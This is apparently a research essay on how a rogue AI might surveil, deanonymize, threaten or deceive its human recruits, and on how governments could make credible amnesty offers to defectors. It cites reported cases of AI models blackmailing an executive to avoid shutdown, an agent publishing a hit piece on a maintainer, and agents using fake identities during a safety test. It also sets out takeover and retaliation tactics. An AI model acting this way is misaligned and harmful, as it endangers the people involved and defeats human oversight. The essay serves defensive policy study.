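A drug cartel has already used hacked data to find informants. In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case of the drug lord "El Chapo", someone connected to his cartel told an agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), the hacker watched people going in and out of the US Embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. He used the official's phone number to obtain a record of calls and the phone's location, and used the city's cameras to follow the official and see whom the official met. The FBI agent on the case said the cartel used this information to intimidate potential witnesses and, in some instances, to kill them.

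The hacker needed one official's phone number and access to one city's cameras. An AI that could do the same could watch hundreds of recruits at once. It would probably start with their phones, since it already sends them instructions there, and it could ask them to install an app "for proof of delivery". Even a call log can be enough to expose an informant. The same audit describes a crime boss who suspected an employee of informing and searched the man's calls for numbers that might belong to the police.

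The AI could also break into police computers and read tips as they arrived. The best measure of that skill is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had strong security controls and, unlike those in earlier tests, no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

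Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the test's limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing safeguards matter less here than they would for ordinary users, since nobody would be enforcing them on a rogue AI. The lack of a security team matters more, because an intruder reading tips for months would have to stay unnoticed the whole time, and the test didn't measure that.

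Real systems can also be harder to break into. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, found that the model solved 39 percent of challenges rated hard and none rated elite. Still, a police force that runs its tip line on an ordinary office network should assume that such a model could read the tips.

A worker can avoid most of this by leaving his phone at home and reporting in person, so that there is no message to intercept. These precautions help less if a camera films him at the door of the police station or the officer types his name into a computer that the AI can read. Meeting the officer in a bank branch, with notes on paper, would be safer. The AI would then have to infer the contact from what the police did next, such as raiding an address that only two people knew.

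### Working out who talked

If the AI reads an anonymous tip, it may be able to work out who wrote it. For example, a courier might report, without giving his name, that he took a blue box to a particular door at three o'clock on Tuesday. A neighbour who read the tip would not know who he was, but the AI would, because it gave that job only to him.

Workers may also talk before they go to the police, for instance by asking on a forum whether anyone else has had a strange delivery job. An AI could often identify the person behind a pseudonym. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and access to web search. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67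 percent), got 25 wrong, and declined to guess for most of the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

These users were easier to find than most, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link their accounts evidently don't mind being known. A worker who posts once from a new account leaves a searcher much less evidence. But the agent had to search the whole web, while a rogue AI would only need to check the post against the few dozen or few hundred people it had hired.

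Watching everyone also produces false alarms. Suppose that 6 of an AI's 300 workers contact the police about it, and that its monitoring catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 294, perhaps because they called the police about something else. It would then flag about five real informers and fifteen innocent workers. If it punished all twenty, three quarters of them would be innocent, and some of those would now have a reason to go to the police. An AI could make fewer errors by checking each case more closely, but each mistake would still lose it a loyal worker and create a witness.

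### What an AI could do to a defector

Blackmail is the best-studied threat. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*, a model running a fictional company's email learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic cautioned that the researchers had limited the models' choices to force a decision (Fortune, 2025). In a follow-up in the same study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to judge first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test.

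In these experiments the model threatened the executive to prevent its own shutdown. The executive wasn't its helper and hadn't betrayed it. Blackmail also works badly as a punishment, because once an AI publishes a recruit's secret, it has nothing left to threaten them with. The threat is more useful before a recruit has gone to the police, to stop them from going.

An AI doesn't need to know someone's secrets to attack them publicly, and one AI agent has already made such an attack. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because contributions had to come from people. The agent researched him and published a post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*. Shambaugh's own analysis on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published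 a Hit Piece on Me*, places the post eight hours into 59 hours of almost unbroken activity by the agent, so a person was probably not directing each step.

The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Shambaugh believed him. The agent's personality file included instructions to push back when necessary and "Don't stand down", so some kind of attack was not a complete surprise. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, treats the incident as an AI turning against a human. But the operator could have switched the agent off at any time, and he left it running for six days after the post.

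Shambaugh was an unusually difficult target. He recognised at once that the author was an AI, had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and had time to publish a reply the same day. Even so, about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent. A courier facing a criminal charge would find it harder to win people over.

AI agents can also use fake identities to pressure people. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and safety filters off. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reports that agents did things outside the task in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure a human maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed.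 A rogue AI could use the same method against a defector by creating many fake people who accuse him of lying.

Theft and false evidence would probably hurt more. An AI that had a recruit's passwords could empty his accounts, although a bank might be able to reverse the transfers. It could also make an innocent courier look like a conspirator by sending the police forged messages in which he discussed the plan, much as Sable falsifies its logs in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. This is dangerous partly because the defenders themselves would then punish the defector. Investigators could compare the messages with the hiring platform's records, but only if they suspected a forgery.

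No case or experiment here shows an AI punishing a person for defecting from it. The blackmail tests show that models will threaten people in some circumstances, the attack on Shambaugh shows that an agent can harm someone who refuses it, and Zero Energy measures a skill that an AI might use to retaliate.

Violence is harder for an AI because it needs somebody else to commit it. The murder offers RUSI describes suggest that willing people exist, but everyone the AI approaches becomes a possible witness to a much worse crime than a delivery. Suppose, for illustration, that it had to ask ten people and each had a 20 percent chance of telling the police. The chance that at least one would tell them is about 89 percent. Police officers also pose as contract killers, and an AI that never meets its recruits would struggle to recognise an undercover officer.

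The AI could try to hide the crime from the person it recruits to attack a defector, as the men behind Kim Jong-nam's murder allegedly did. That murder took a military poison, several rehearsals and handlers at the scene, which is a lot of effort to punish a courier for defecting.

### When punishment isn't worth it

An AI that cared only about its goals would punish a defector when

*S* + *D* > *eV*

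Here *S* is what the AI gains by silencing the recruit, *D* is what it gains by frightening other recruits, *e* is how much the punishment raises the chance that the defenders find it, and *V* is what it would lose if they did. Like the recruit's rule, this is a simplification, and an AI might behave vindictively without calculating anything. MJ Rathbun, for example, gained little from its post and became notorious for it.

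An AI would gain almost nothing by silencing most pieceworkers. A courier can tell the police everything he knows in ten minutes, so they would already have the information by the time the AI found out. The Mafia had more to gain from attacking witnesses because a trial came months or years after the first confession, and a frightened witness could still retract his statement.

Deterrence is difficult too. A Mafia murder warns other members because they know who did it and why. An AI's unwitting recruits would see only a news story about a courier who had been robbed. To frighten them, the AI would have to explain that the courier had betrayed it, which would reveal that they too were working for an AI.

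*S* is large for someone who knows where the servers are and hasn't yet told the defenders. The AI would have good reason to act fast, so the defenders would need to start protecting him as soon as he contacts them, before they have checked his story. Once he has told them the location, the AI would do better to move its files than to take revenge.

An AI can get much of the benefit of punishment from threats alone if its helpers know they are working for it. It could privately tell each helper what it would do if they defected, and mention where their children go to school. The helpers would have no way to know whether it was bluffing. Such a message takes almost no effort to send, but it is also evidence that a frightened helper could take to the police, who could try to trace it. While an AI is in hiding, fear of retaliation is likely to keep more helpers quiet than retaliation itself.

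Defenders would also have AI systems, which could watch police networks for intruders around the clock, something nobody was doing in the Zero Energy test, and check incriminating messages for signs of forgery. These systems might be less capable than the rogue AI, but they would start with advantages it lacks, including lawful access to the networks they guard and to bank and platform records.

### Hiding from a searcher of data

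Moving a witness to another city works well against gunmen because they have to travel, ask around and be seen, which makes a distant search slower and riskier. But an AI searching through data can examine a photograph taken 2,000 miles away as easily as one taken next door.

Fraser Sampson, a former British commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, wrote an opinion article about informants called *Exposed*. He points out that face-matching tools can connect a person's new life to old photographs of graduations, amateur plays and fun runs. Staying offline doesn't solve the problem, because friends and relatives now take silence as a sign that something is wrong. Bank identity checks meant to catch impostors may also catch a witness living under a state-issued name. A chance image can also reveal where someone is. Sampson mentions an Italian mafia boss who escaped from prison in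 2002 and whom detectives found about twenty years later, after spotting him on Google Street View in Spain.

A 2015 MediaPost report on witness protection warned that relatives might also give away a witness's location by posting a photograph. An AI that hired the recruit online may have good pictures of his face, since many employers on RentAHuman ask for photographs or proof of identity.

Financial data is a limited threat to defectors, because an AI would already have to know about some of a person's purchases to find him in anonymised records. The Inspector General's audit cites an MIT finding that the places and times of four card transactions were enough to identify the right person 90 percent of the time. An AI might know these details for a courier whose shopping it had ordered, and could then look through his other purchases for a train ticket to police headquarters. It wouldn't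 know where or when a witness shopped after he had moved and changed his card.

Relocation would therefore still help, especially against hired violence, but the witness's data would need protection too. The record linking his old and new names should be kept on paper or on a computer with no network connection, and only a few officials should have access to it. Those officials would need separate phones for meeting him, since the cartel's hacker found his targets by following an FBI official. Somebody would have to remove old photographs of the witness where websites allowed it, and persuade his relatives to stop posting new ones. Defenders could also run their own AI searches for him every week, which would cost a few dollars each, far less than a new house, and fix whatever they found.

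Police forces aren't ready for this kind of surveillance. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI, which had ranked it among its top risks, still lacked a clear line of authority for responding to a breach. The FBI's compulsory awareness course lasts 45 minutes and is taken every two years. MS-ISAC's *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025), a report by an American network for state and local cybersecurity, covers weak points from police IT systems to radios and Bluetooth devices, and recommends stricter security standards, rules for phones and guidance on what officers put online.

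Governments couldn't relocate every defector. The American witness protection programme has taken in roughly 350 people a year, including relatives, while one AI might have hired hundreds of workers in dozens of countries. Most of those workers wouldn't need a new name. A courier who has sent one tip needs police who keep his identity off their networks, a bank that will freeze suspicious transfers, and an officer he can call if forged evidence appears. Governments could then reserve full protection for the few people who know enough that the AI might try to silence them.

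### Once the AI controls territory

All this assumes that the AI is in hiding and its recruits live under a working government. In Kalyvas's terms, the defenders control the territory, so informing should be fairly safe. His account relies on neighbours to denounce defectors, but the AI can learn who talked from phones and cameras, even in cities where it has no supporters. Even if it knows a defector's address in such a city, though, it still needs a loyal armed person to go there, and sending one risks exposing the AI.

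If the AI took over a country, it would lose its reasons for restraint. It would no longer be hiding, so *e* would hardly matter, and it could announce punishments to frighten everyone else. It could use police, soldiers or robots for violence instead of recruiting strangers. It would also have the kind of surveillance that Shulman expects to crush organised resistance. Merely leaving a phone at home would be suspicious, and there might be no honest police to report to.

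Some governments could also host the AI while others fight it, as in AI Futures Project's scenario. A technician at a data centre in a host country would face the local police if he talked, while a courier in a country fighting the AI would face little more than threats and online attacks. The technician would know far more, so the defenders would want to get him and his family across a border before he told them anything the AI could trace back to him.

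## Can defenders make an offer that recruits believe?

Defenders who try to persuade a recruit to defect face what economists call a commitment problem. Suppose they promise a data-centre technician immunity, money and a new home if he tells them where the AI's computers are. Once he has told them, they gain nothing more by keeping the promise, and the government could imprison him and still use the information. If he expects this, he may say nothing, even though both sides would have gained from the bargain.

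A recruit could try to sell his information in instalments, but something like an address is worth little until it is complete. Returning to the group after defecting is also hard. Gelot and Khadka (2025), in *Social reintegration of former al-Shabaab militants*, quote a Somali official who said that men who leave the jihadist group al-Shabaab under an amnesty "have crossed a point of no return", because the group's intelligence service may hunt them. The official thought that having no way back made them more acceptable to their new neighbours, but it also leaves them with nowhere to turn if the government lets them down.

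### What holds a government to its promise

Suppose that keeping a promise costs the government *K*, and that breaking it would put off *n* later defectors, each worth *B* to the defenders. If only its reputation were at stake, the government would keep its word when

*K* < *nB*

In mafia cases, *n* stays large for decades because prosecutors always need another witness. A rogue AI might be a one-time emergency, so *n* could drop to almost nothing on the day the defenders win, when the public most wants somebody punished. A government that expected more rogue AIs would have a reason to keep its promises, but a recruit can't count on that.

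Courts can hold a government to its promises even after its reputation has stopped mattering, so a recruit who distrusts the police has to trust only the judges. In *Santobello v. New York* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must keep the promises that led a defendant to plead guilty. In England, a 2005 statute lets certain prosecutors issue a written immunity notice, which bars prosecution for the offences it describes unless the person breaks its conditions. Italy also put its offer to mafiosi into a statute.

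Most recruits will never read a statute, so for them the treatment of earlier defectors is better evidence of whether an offer is real. Crisis Group's *An Exit from Boko Haram?* (2021) examined Operation Safe Corridor, the Nigerian army's programme for people who leave Boko Haram. Several graduates said they had expected soldiers to execute them and had never considered surrendering until they heard radio broadcasts or picked up leaflets dropped from aircraft. Defectors often kept in touch with people still in the group, so members heard how the army treated those who left.

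An AI's pieceworkers don't know one another, so such news wouldn't spread by itself. The defenders would have to publicise their successes, but a defector who appears on television is easier for the AI to find. The AI could also release a fake video of him complaining that the police had cheated him. Published court decisions with the names removed would be safer, though less moving than a television appearance.

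### Broken promises in Colombia

Colombia's right-wing paramilitary leaders, many of them involved in the cocaine trade, began negotiating with the government in 2002. Human Rights Watch reports that in exchange for disbanding their forces, they wanted to avoid real punishment, including extradition to the United States on drug charges. *COLOMBIA: Extradition of Paramilitary Chiefs* (Vieira, 2008) says that a 2005 law setting the terms protected them from extradition as long as they complied with it. On 13 May 2008, the government extradited 14 of them to the United States.

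*Colombia: Extradition of paramilitary leaders* records the government's defence that the men had broken the agreement first. Some of them may have. But a conditional amnesty is only as reliable as whoever decides whether the defector has met the conditions, and here that was the same government that had promised the amnesty.

Joakim Kreutz and Enzo Nussio treated the surprise extraditions as a natural experiment. In *Destroying Trust in Government* (2019), they report that ordinary ex-paramilitaries lost much of their trust in the government, while former guerrillas, who were not part of that peace deal, did not. The ex-paramilitaries seem to have reacted more to the broken commitment than to any harm they suffered personally, even though Colombians regarded the paramilitaries as especially opportunistic. The study measured trust, so it doesn't show how many people would have refused a later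 offer.

Colombia also lost information because of the extraditions. FIP, a Colombian think tank, counted at least 28 former paramilitary leaders sent to the United States before a Colombian court changed its position. FIP concluded that the policy had helped drug prosecutors but hurt Colombian investigations into atrocities.

The same fear damaged the later peace with the FARC. In 2018 Colombia arrested Jesús Santrich, one of the group's negotiators, on American drug charges. Just Security's *Is Colombia Trapped in "War Mode?"* reports that the country's Truth Commission concluded his case broke many former rebels' confidence. According to the commission, uncertainty about extradition, distrust of prosecutors and doubts about the government's ability to keep its promises led thousands of ex-combatants to take up arms again. Because the commission names several causes, extradition may account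 for only part of that number.

### Broken promises in Nigeria

Nigeria used leaflets to promise Boko Haram members that they would survive surrender, but the army did not always keep that promise. Crisis Group interviewed 23 people who had been through Safe Corridor, 13 of them active recruits. Almost all described threats, beatings or torture during their first interrogations. Some who had surrendered voluntarily spent as long as three years in custody, and some people died in custody. A man held at Giwa Barracks, a military detention centre, said two or three people a week died in his cell. Several interviewees said they would have hesitated to defect had they known how they would be treated.

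ISS's *Understanding the dangerous journey from Boko Haram to rehabilitation* reports that other defectors said they regretted surrendering. The Nigerian military disputed this and pointed to the many people still surrendering every day. But some defectors could regret surrendering while people who haven't heard about the military detention center at Giwa barracks keep coming.

The people who make a promise are often not the people who must carry it out. For *Managing Armed Group Defections*, Adebayo and Watson (2025) interviewed a researcher who had visited a Safe Corridor facility and been told by a soldier that they were going to see "these guys that we were not allowed to kill". A technician who surrendered after an AI had killed thousands of people might meet officers who felt the same way about him.

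Borno, the state at the centre of the insurgency, later made a better offer. It promised defectors that they would not go to the interrogation centre at Giwa and that families could stay together. The state needed the army's cooperation to keep this promise, because the army received defectors first. It persuaded the army to hand over anyone who surrendered voluntarily, and a presidential committee recognised the arrangement in 2022.

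About 160,000 people had left Boko Haram's factions by March 2024, but not all of them left because of the new terms. The wave began when one faction's leader died in 2021 and a rival faction freed his captives, and most of the early arrivals were not fighters. Still, HumAngle's *Military's Conduct Encouraging Defection Of Boko Haram Fighters* reported that good treatment of those who had surrendered was encouraging others to surrender.

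The money then fell short, and defectors left the camps with 100,000 naira (about $67), often without the tools for the trades they had learned. A former member who now helps the government bring people out told Adebayo and Watson that departures had fallen considerably because the government wasn't keeping its promises of support. Programme administrators had the same worry, according to ISS's *Borno Model's valuable lessons on handling Boko Haram deserters*. These are the opinions of people close to the programme, and departures may instead have fallen because fewer members still wanted to leave. The government might have done better to promise less and pay it in full.

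### Many countries, and harm too great to forgive

Nigeria and Colombia had programmes for defectors, but an AI's recruits might have to surrender to officials who had never heard of such a programme. A police officer can take a statement but usually can't promise immunity, and a legislature might need months to pass a law allowing it. If the AI needed only a short period of secrecy, anything its recruits revealed by then might no longer hurt it.

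Recruits may also need promises from several governments at once. Colombia's paramilitary leaders were tried in another country after making a deal with Colombia. A courier in Spain who unknowingly carried supplies for an attack in Britain, on instructions from servers in a third country, could face the same problem. Krook notes that Britain has been extending its criminal law to cover companies abroad, and suggests that it might do the same for crimes that AI agents facilitate across borders. Each extension adds a prosecutor whose promise the courier needs. To use invented figures, if five countries could charge him and each had an independent 90 percent chance of honouring an amnesty, the chance that all five would honour it is 59 percent. A treaty that barred its members from prosecuting or extraditing anyone for what he disclosed under another member's amnesty would remove most of this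 risk.

Some crimes may be too terrible for any government to forgive. Even Nigeria's limited offer to low-level recruits angered people. Ali Ndume, a senator from Borno, complained in 2020 that insurgents received amnesty without apologising to their victims. In 2026, when Nigeria planned to return more than 700 former fighters to civilian life, DW reported that the plan was causing renewed pain in the communities that had suffered most. If an AI's pandemic had killed a million people, a politician who freed the man who grew the virus would probably lose the next election.

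But an amnesty that excludes everyone involved in mass killing also excludes the people who know most about it. Nigeria's Safe Corridor program was for low-level recruits, yet at least twice the authorities sent it small groups that included senior jihadists who had traded intelligence for their freedom.

The terms could depend on what a recruit knew when he did the work, regardless of the consequences. They would then cover a courier who delivered a sealed box without knowing that it held a pathogen. For someone who did know, a fixed, shorter sentence may be the most lenient offer that the public would accept and that he could believe. Governments would find such terms easier to enact before an attack than after one.

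### Offers that come from the AI

An AI could test its helpers' loyalty by posing as the defenders. It might copy the government's amnesty website, call helpers in the voice of a known police officer, and offer them immunity. Anyone who accepted would reveal their disloyalty. The AI wouldn't need to punish them, since it could stop telling them anything important. Helpers who heard about such tests would learn to ignore every offer, including real ones.

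Czechoslovakia's secret police staged false escapes to catch people who wanted to flee the country. In an operation called Kámen ("stone"), which began in 1948, agents posing as smugglers led them to a fake border. On the far side, supposed American officers congratulated them and asked who had helped them. The refugees often gave their friends' names, and the police arrested them all. The historian Igor Lukes describes the operation in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. An AI could fake the officer's voice and paperwork by itself, but it would need human accomplices to set up the physical location.

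The recruit's decision rule gives an idea of how much damage this could do. He defects when

*cA* − *rH* > *qW* − *dP*

Suppose a paid helper knows he works for a rogue AI. The numbers here are invented. The defenders' offer is worth *A* = 100 to him, and he puts the chance that they will keep it at *c* = 0.6. The harm to him from retaliation would be *H* = 300, and the chance of it is *r* = 0.1. The AI offers him *W* = 80, and the chance that it will deliver is *q* = 0.5. If he stays, the chance that the defenders catch him is *d* = 0.2, and the penalty is *P* = 200.

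Defecting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 30 to him, and staying is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.2 × 200 = 0, so he defects.

Now suppose he learns that half of all such offers come from the AI. If he answers one of these false offers, he gets nothing and has a 0.3 chance of suffering retaliation. Averaged over true and false offers, *c* falls to 0.3 and *r* rises to 0.2. Defecting is now worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = −30, so he stays, even though the defenders haven't changed their offer.

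| Share of offers that are fake | Value of the real offer (*A*) | *c* | *r* | Defecting | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 30 | 0 |
| one in ten | 100 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 18 | 0 |
| half | 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −30 | 0 |
| half | 200 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

If half the offers are fake, doubling the reward only makes the recruit indifferent between accepting and refusing, while cutting the share of fakes to one in ten persuades him to accept with no extra money. Defenders with a fixed budget should probably spend it first on a way for recruits to check who is making the offer.

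The simplest way for recruits to check that an offer is real is to go to an official building in person. A government could announce, years before any emergency, that it will never make such an offer by message or telephone, and that anyone who wants to accept one should walk into a police station or embassy. The AI could still send fake offers, but recruits would know to distrust them. The officers there would need to know what to do with anyone who came.

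### What current law offers an AI's helpers

Lawmakers have been writing protections for people who warn about AI, mostly for the staff of AI companies. The main American proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who warn of a serious, clearly identified danger to the public or to national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Someone whose employer punished them for speaking up could get their job back, with double back pay and compensation.

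In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons put nearly identical protections into an amendment to the annual defence bill, and a broader draft called the Great American AI Act has its own version. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticise the bills in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* for covering only people a company pays, which leaves out unpaid outside testers. California already protects AI employees who report catastrophic risks, and LawAI lists similar bills in Illinois and Colorado.

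These measures could help defenders in one important case, by letting an engineer at an AI company who discovers that a model has slipped out of its developer's control report it without losing his career. If he had also taken the model's money to hide it, the federal bill would protect his job but would not keep him out of prison. Gitau and colleagues describe no amnesty or reward in the bill. It would do almost nothing for a courier hired on RentAHuman, because a court cannot order a rogue AI to reinstate him.

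European law has a similar limit. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers self-employed workers, but it mainly protects against retaliation at work and gives no general pardon for crimes.

The closest thing to an amnesty in this debate is for AIs, not their human recruits. The essay *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes paying AI systems that admit to having goals their developers didn't intend, and uses the phrase "Amnesty for misaligned AIs". To make the promise credible, humans would put it in writing, set aside a fund for it, and pay small rewards at once so that AIs had some reason to believe the large ones would follow.

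The same methods would work more easily for people, because they can open bank accounts and hire lawyers. A government could place the reward money with an independent trustee before anyone came forward. It could also let a judge decide whether a defector had kept his side of the bargain, which would have avoided the weakness in Colombia's deal.

Until a legislature acts, recruits would depend on ordinary plea bargains and immunity agreements. These can be reliable for the technician, who has a lawyer and something valuable to offer, but a prosecutor has less reason to spend a week negotiating with each of 300 couriers.

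### Does legal liability help or frighten?

What a government can offer in an amnesty depends on what the recruit is guilty of, and an unwitting recruit may be guilty of nothing. Krook illustrates the innocent-agent principle with an old English case in which a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife, who didn't know about the poison. A courier who delivers a sealed box without knowing what is in it is in the same position as the wife.

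Under English law, Krook explains, an accomplice must at least know "the essential matters" that make up the crime. A worker who suspects something and deliberately avoids asking may also be guilty, because courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge.

Krook also writes that accomplices generally escape liability if the crime never takes place, citing a 2006 Law Commission paper. Parliament changed the law the following year. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, someone who intentionally helps with a crime can be guilty even if nobody goes on to commit it. Someone who knowingly helps with an AI's plot and then reports it in time to stop it therefore still needs an amnesty in England.

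Krook would go further for some workers. He proposes strict liability for workers and users of AI agents where the risks are common knowledge, which means a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove intent or negligence. He doesn't say which offences this would cover. But his detailed discussion of workers suggests a milder standard, a duty to take reasonable care. A worker would breach it by accepting a huge transfer of money from an AI without asking questions.

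The argument for more liability is that it gives prosecutors something to trade. If every courier is guilty, each has a reason to want a deal. But a courier could also keep quiet, and a harsher law makes coming forward more frightening. Which effect is stronger depends on two probabilities.

Consider a courier who has finished his only job. If he reports it, he gets a reward *R*, but there is a chance of 1 − *c* that the authorities break their word and he suffers the penalty *P*. If he keeps quiet, he suffers *P* with chance *d*. Leaving retaliation aside, he reports when

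*R* > (1 − *c* − *d*)*P*

A heavier penalty makes him less likely to report when *c* + *d* is less than 1, and more likely when the sum is greater than 1.

Suppose *c* is 0.6 and a courier whom nobody has noticed puts his chance of being caught at 0.05. With a penalty equivalent to $10,000, he would want more than $3,500 to report, and doubling the penalty would double that figure. If the hiring platform has just written to him about the job, he might put *d* at 0.5. He would then report without any reward, and a heavier penalty would strengthen his reasons. (These numbers are invented too.)

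So strict liability would work best on recruits the defenders have already found, and worst on those they haven't, whose tips they need most. A sensible law might exempt unwitting workers who report promptly, but still penalize those who continue after a personal warning.

An exemption won't help someone who hasn't heard of it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a US Government Accountability Office report which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting problems even when the agreements have no legal force, because employees don't know that. A frightened courier is no more likely to know the law on innocent agents. The defenders would have to tell him plainly that he has probably done nothing wrong, and then treat him that way.

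Krook points out that when investigators can't identify who set an AI to work, the hired worker may be the only human they can find, so they will have a strong incentive to hold him responsible. Such pressure can lead to false confessions. In Nigeria, security officers beat civilians who had fled Boko Haram's territory until they said they belonged to the group. The former inmates Crisis Group interviewed thought that no more than a quarter of the people in Safe Corridor's camp were the committed recruits it was meant for.

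Still, the worker may have evidence worth trading. Krook imagines an AI telling the worker that its user asked for one thing but that it has decided to ask him for another. That message could be the only proof that the AI was acting on its own, and a developer or user facing blame for the crime would very much want to know its contents.

### What the AI can promise

The AI's best offers are those it can honour immediately. It can pay a courier within minutes of every delivery. Carl Shulman similarly told Patel that an AI trying to win over a country would face obvious problems of trust, but could hand over some technology whose benefits the country could verify at once.

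In one of Shulman's examples, an AI releases a deadly disease after developing the cure, then gives the cure only to people who surrender. Others would see that those who surrendered were still alive, which is the kind of proof Nigeria's defectors wanted before they trusted the army.

The AI's larger promises, such as wealth or safety after it has taken over, are harder to believe. By then a recruit could not sue the AI or vote it out, and it may have no further use for him. The essay on compensating misaligned AIs gives several reasons why AIs that took power might not reward the weaker AIs that had helped them: they might not care about keeping promises or paying for work, and they might always want more resources. These reasons apply at least as strongly to human helpers. The essay also raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make binding commitments to one another by changing their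 own code, but this would do little to reassure a courier who couldn't read the code.

Shulman thinks such promises might nevertheless be true, because treating its helpers well "wouldn't be that costly" for an AI that controlled the world's resources. He also thinks people threatened with immediate death might accept the AI's word for lack of a better option. Patel was more doubtful that governments would believe such promises, but he offered Lyndon Johnson as an example of a successful false ally. Johnson persuaded Southern segregationists for decades that he was on their side, then as president did far more for civil rights than they had expected.

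Shulman's historical example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico, an analogy he credits to an OpenAI employee. He says small bands of Spaniards overthrew the Aztec empire with the help of local peoples who resented it. In his account, these allies made up the overwhelming majority of their army, and the Spaniards gradually subjugated them all afterwards.

Historians support the first half of this. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) stresses how heavily the Spaniards depended on native allies, who vastly outnumbered them. The allies' later fortunes were more varied. Tlaxcala, the most important ally, kept its own governing council, and the Crown did not hand its people over to individual conquistadors, though it did this to many others. Charles Gibson's *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952) describes these privileges and their limits. The Tlaxcalans still owed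 the Crown maize every year, epidemics killed a large part of the population, and by the end of the century the city was in decline.

Huejotzingo, a neighbouring city that had also helped Cortés, did worse. In 1560 its council wrote to King Philip II to protest against a crushing increase in tribute (translated in James Lockhart, *We People Here*, 1993). The council reminded the king that its people had never fought the Spaniards, whereas the Tlaxcalans had fought them before joining them.

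Shulman is right that the allies ended up as subjects, but some of them got part of what they hoped for. Tlaxcala sent delegations to Spain and argued its case before a king who had authority over the conquistadors and still needed loyal subjects in Mexico. Nobody would have authority over an AI that had taken over, and it might not need subjects. The Tlaxcalans also had good reason to take the risk, since they were already at war with the Aztecs. A recruit who hates his own government may likewise accept a doubtful promise from the AI because he thinks he has little to lose.

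### Who the recruit thinks will win

The defenders can pay a recruit's pension or guard his house only if they win. His confidence that he will get what they offer is therefore *c* = *wk*, where *w* is the chance he gives them of winning and *k* is the chance he gives them of keeping their word if they do. If *k* is 0.75 and *w* is 0.8, *c* is 0.6. If *w* drops to 0.4, *c* drops to 0.3, and it would be only 0.4 even if he were certain that they would keep their word.

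Bad news for the defenders also makes staying more attractive. The helper in the example might put the chance that the AI delivers at 0.7 and the chance that the defenders catch him at 0.1. Staying would then be worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.1 × 200 = 36, up from 0. If he also thinks that retaliation has become more likely, at *r* = 0.2, defecting is worth −30. Staying is then worth 66 more to him than defecting, although nobody has made him a new offer.

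Crisis Group found the same pattern in reverse in Nigeria, where growing doubt about the insurgency's prospects was one of the usual reasons for leaving. If a rogue AI's helpers expect it to win, they may stay, which makes it more likely to win. The AI would therefore have a strong incentive to exaggerate its successes to them, and they might have no other source they trusted.

If recruits doubt that the defenders will win, an amnesty loses less of its value than the other parts of the offer, because defenders who lose will be unable to prosecute anyway. Money can also keep some of its value if the defector gets it on the first day and can spend it before the outcome is clear. Protection depends most on victory, because the defector needs it most if the AI wins, when nobody may be left to provide it. A technician who thinks the AI will probably win might still accept immunity and cash for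 himself, but he would be much harder to persuade if he had children to protect.
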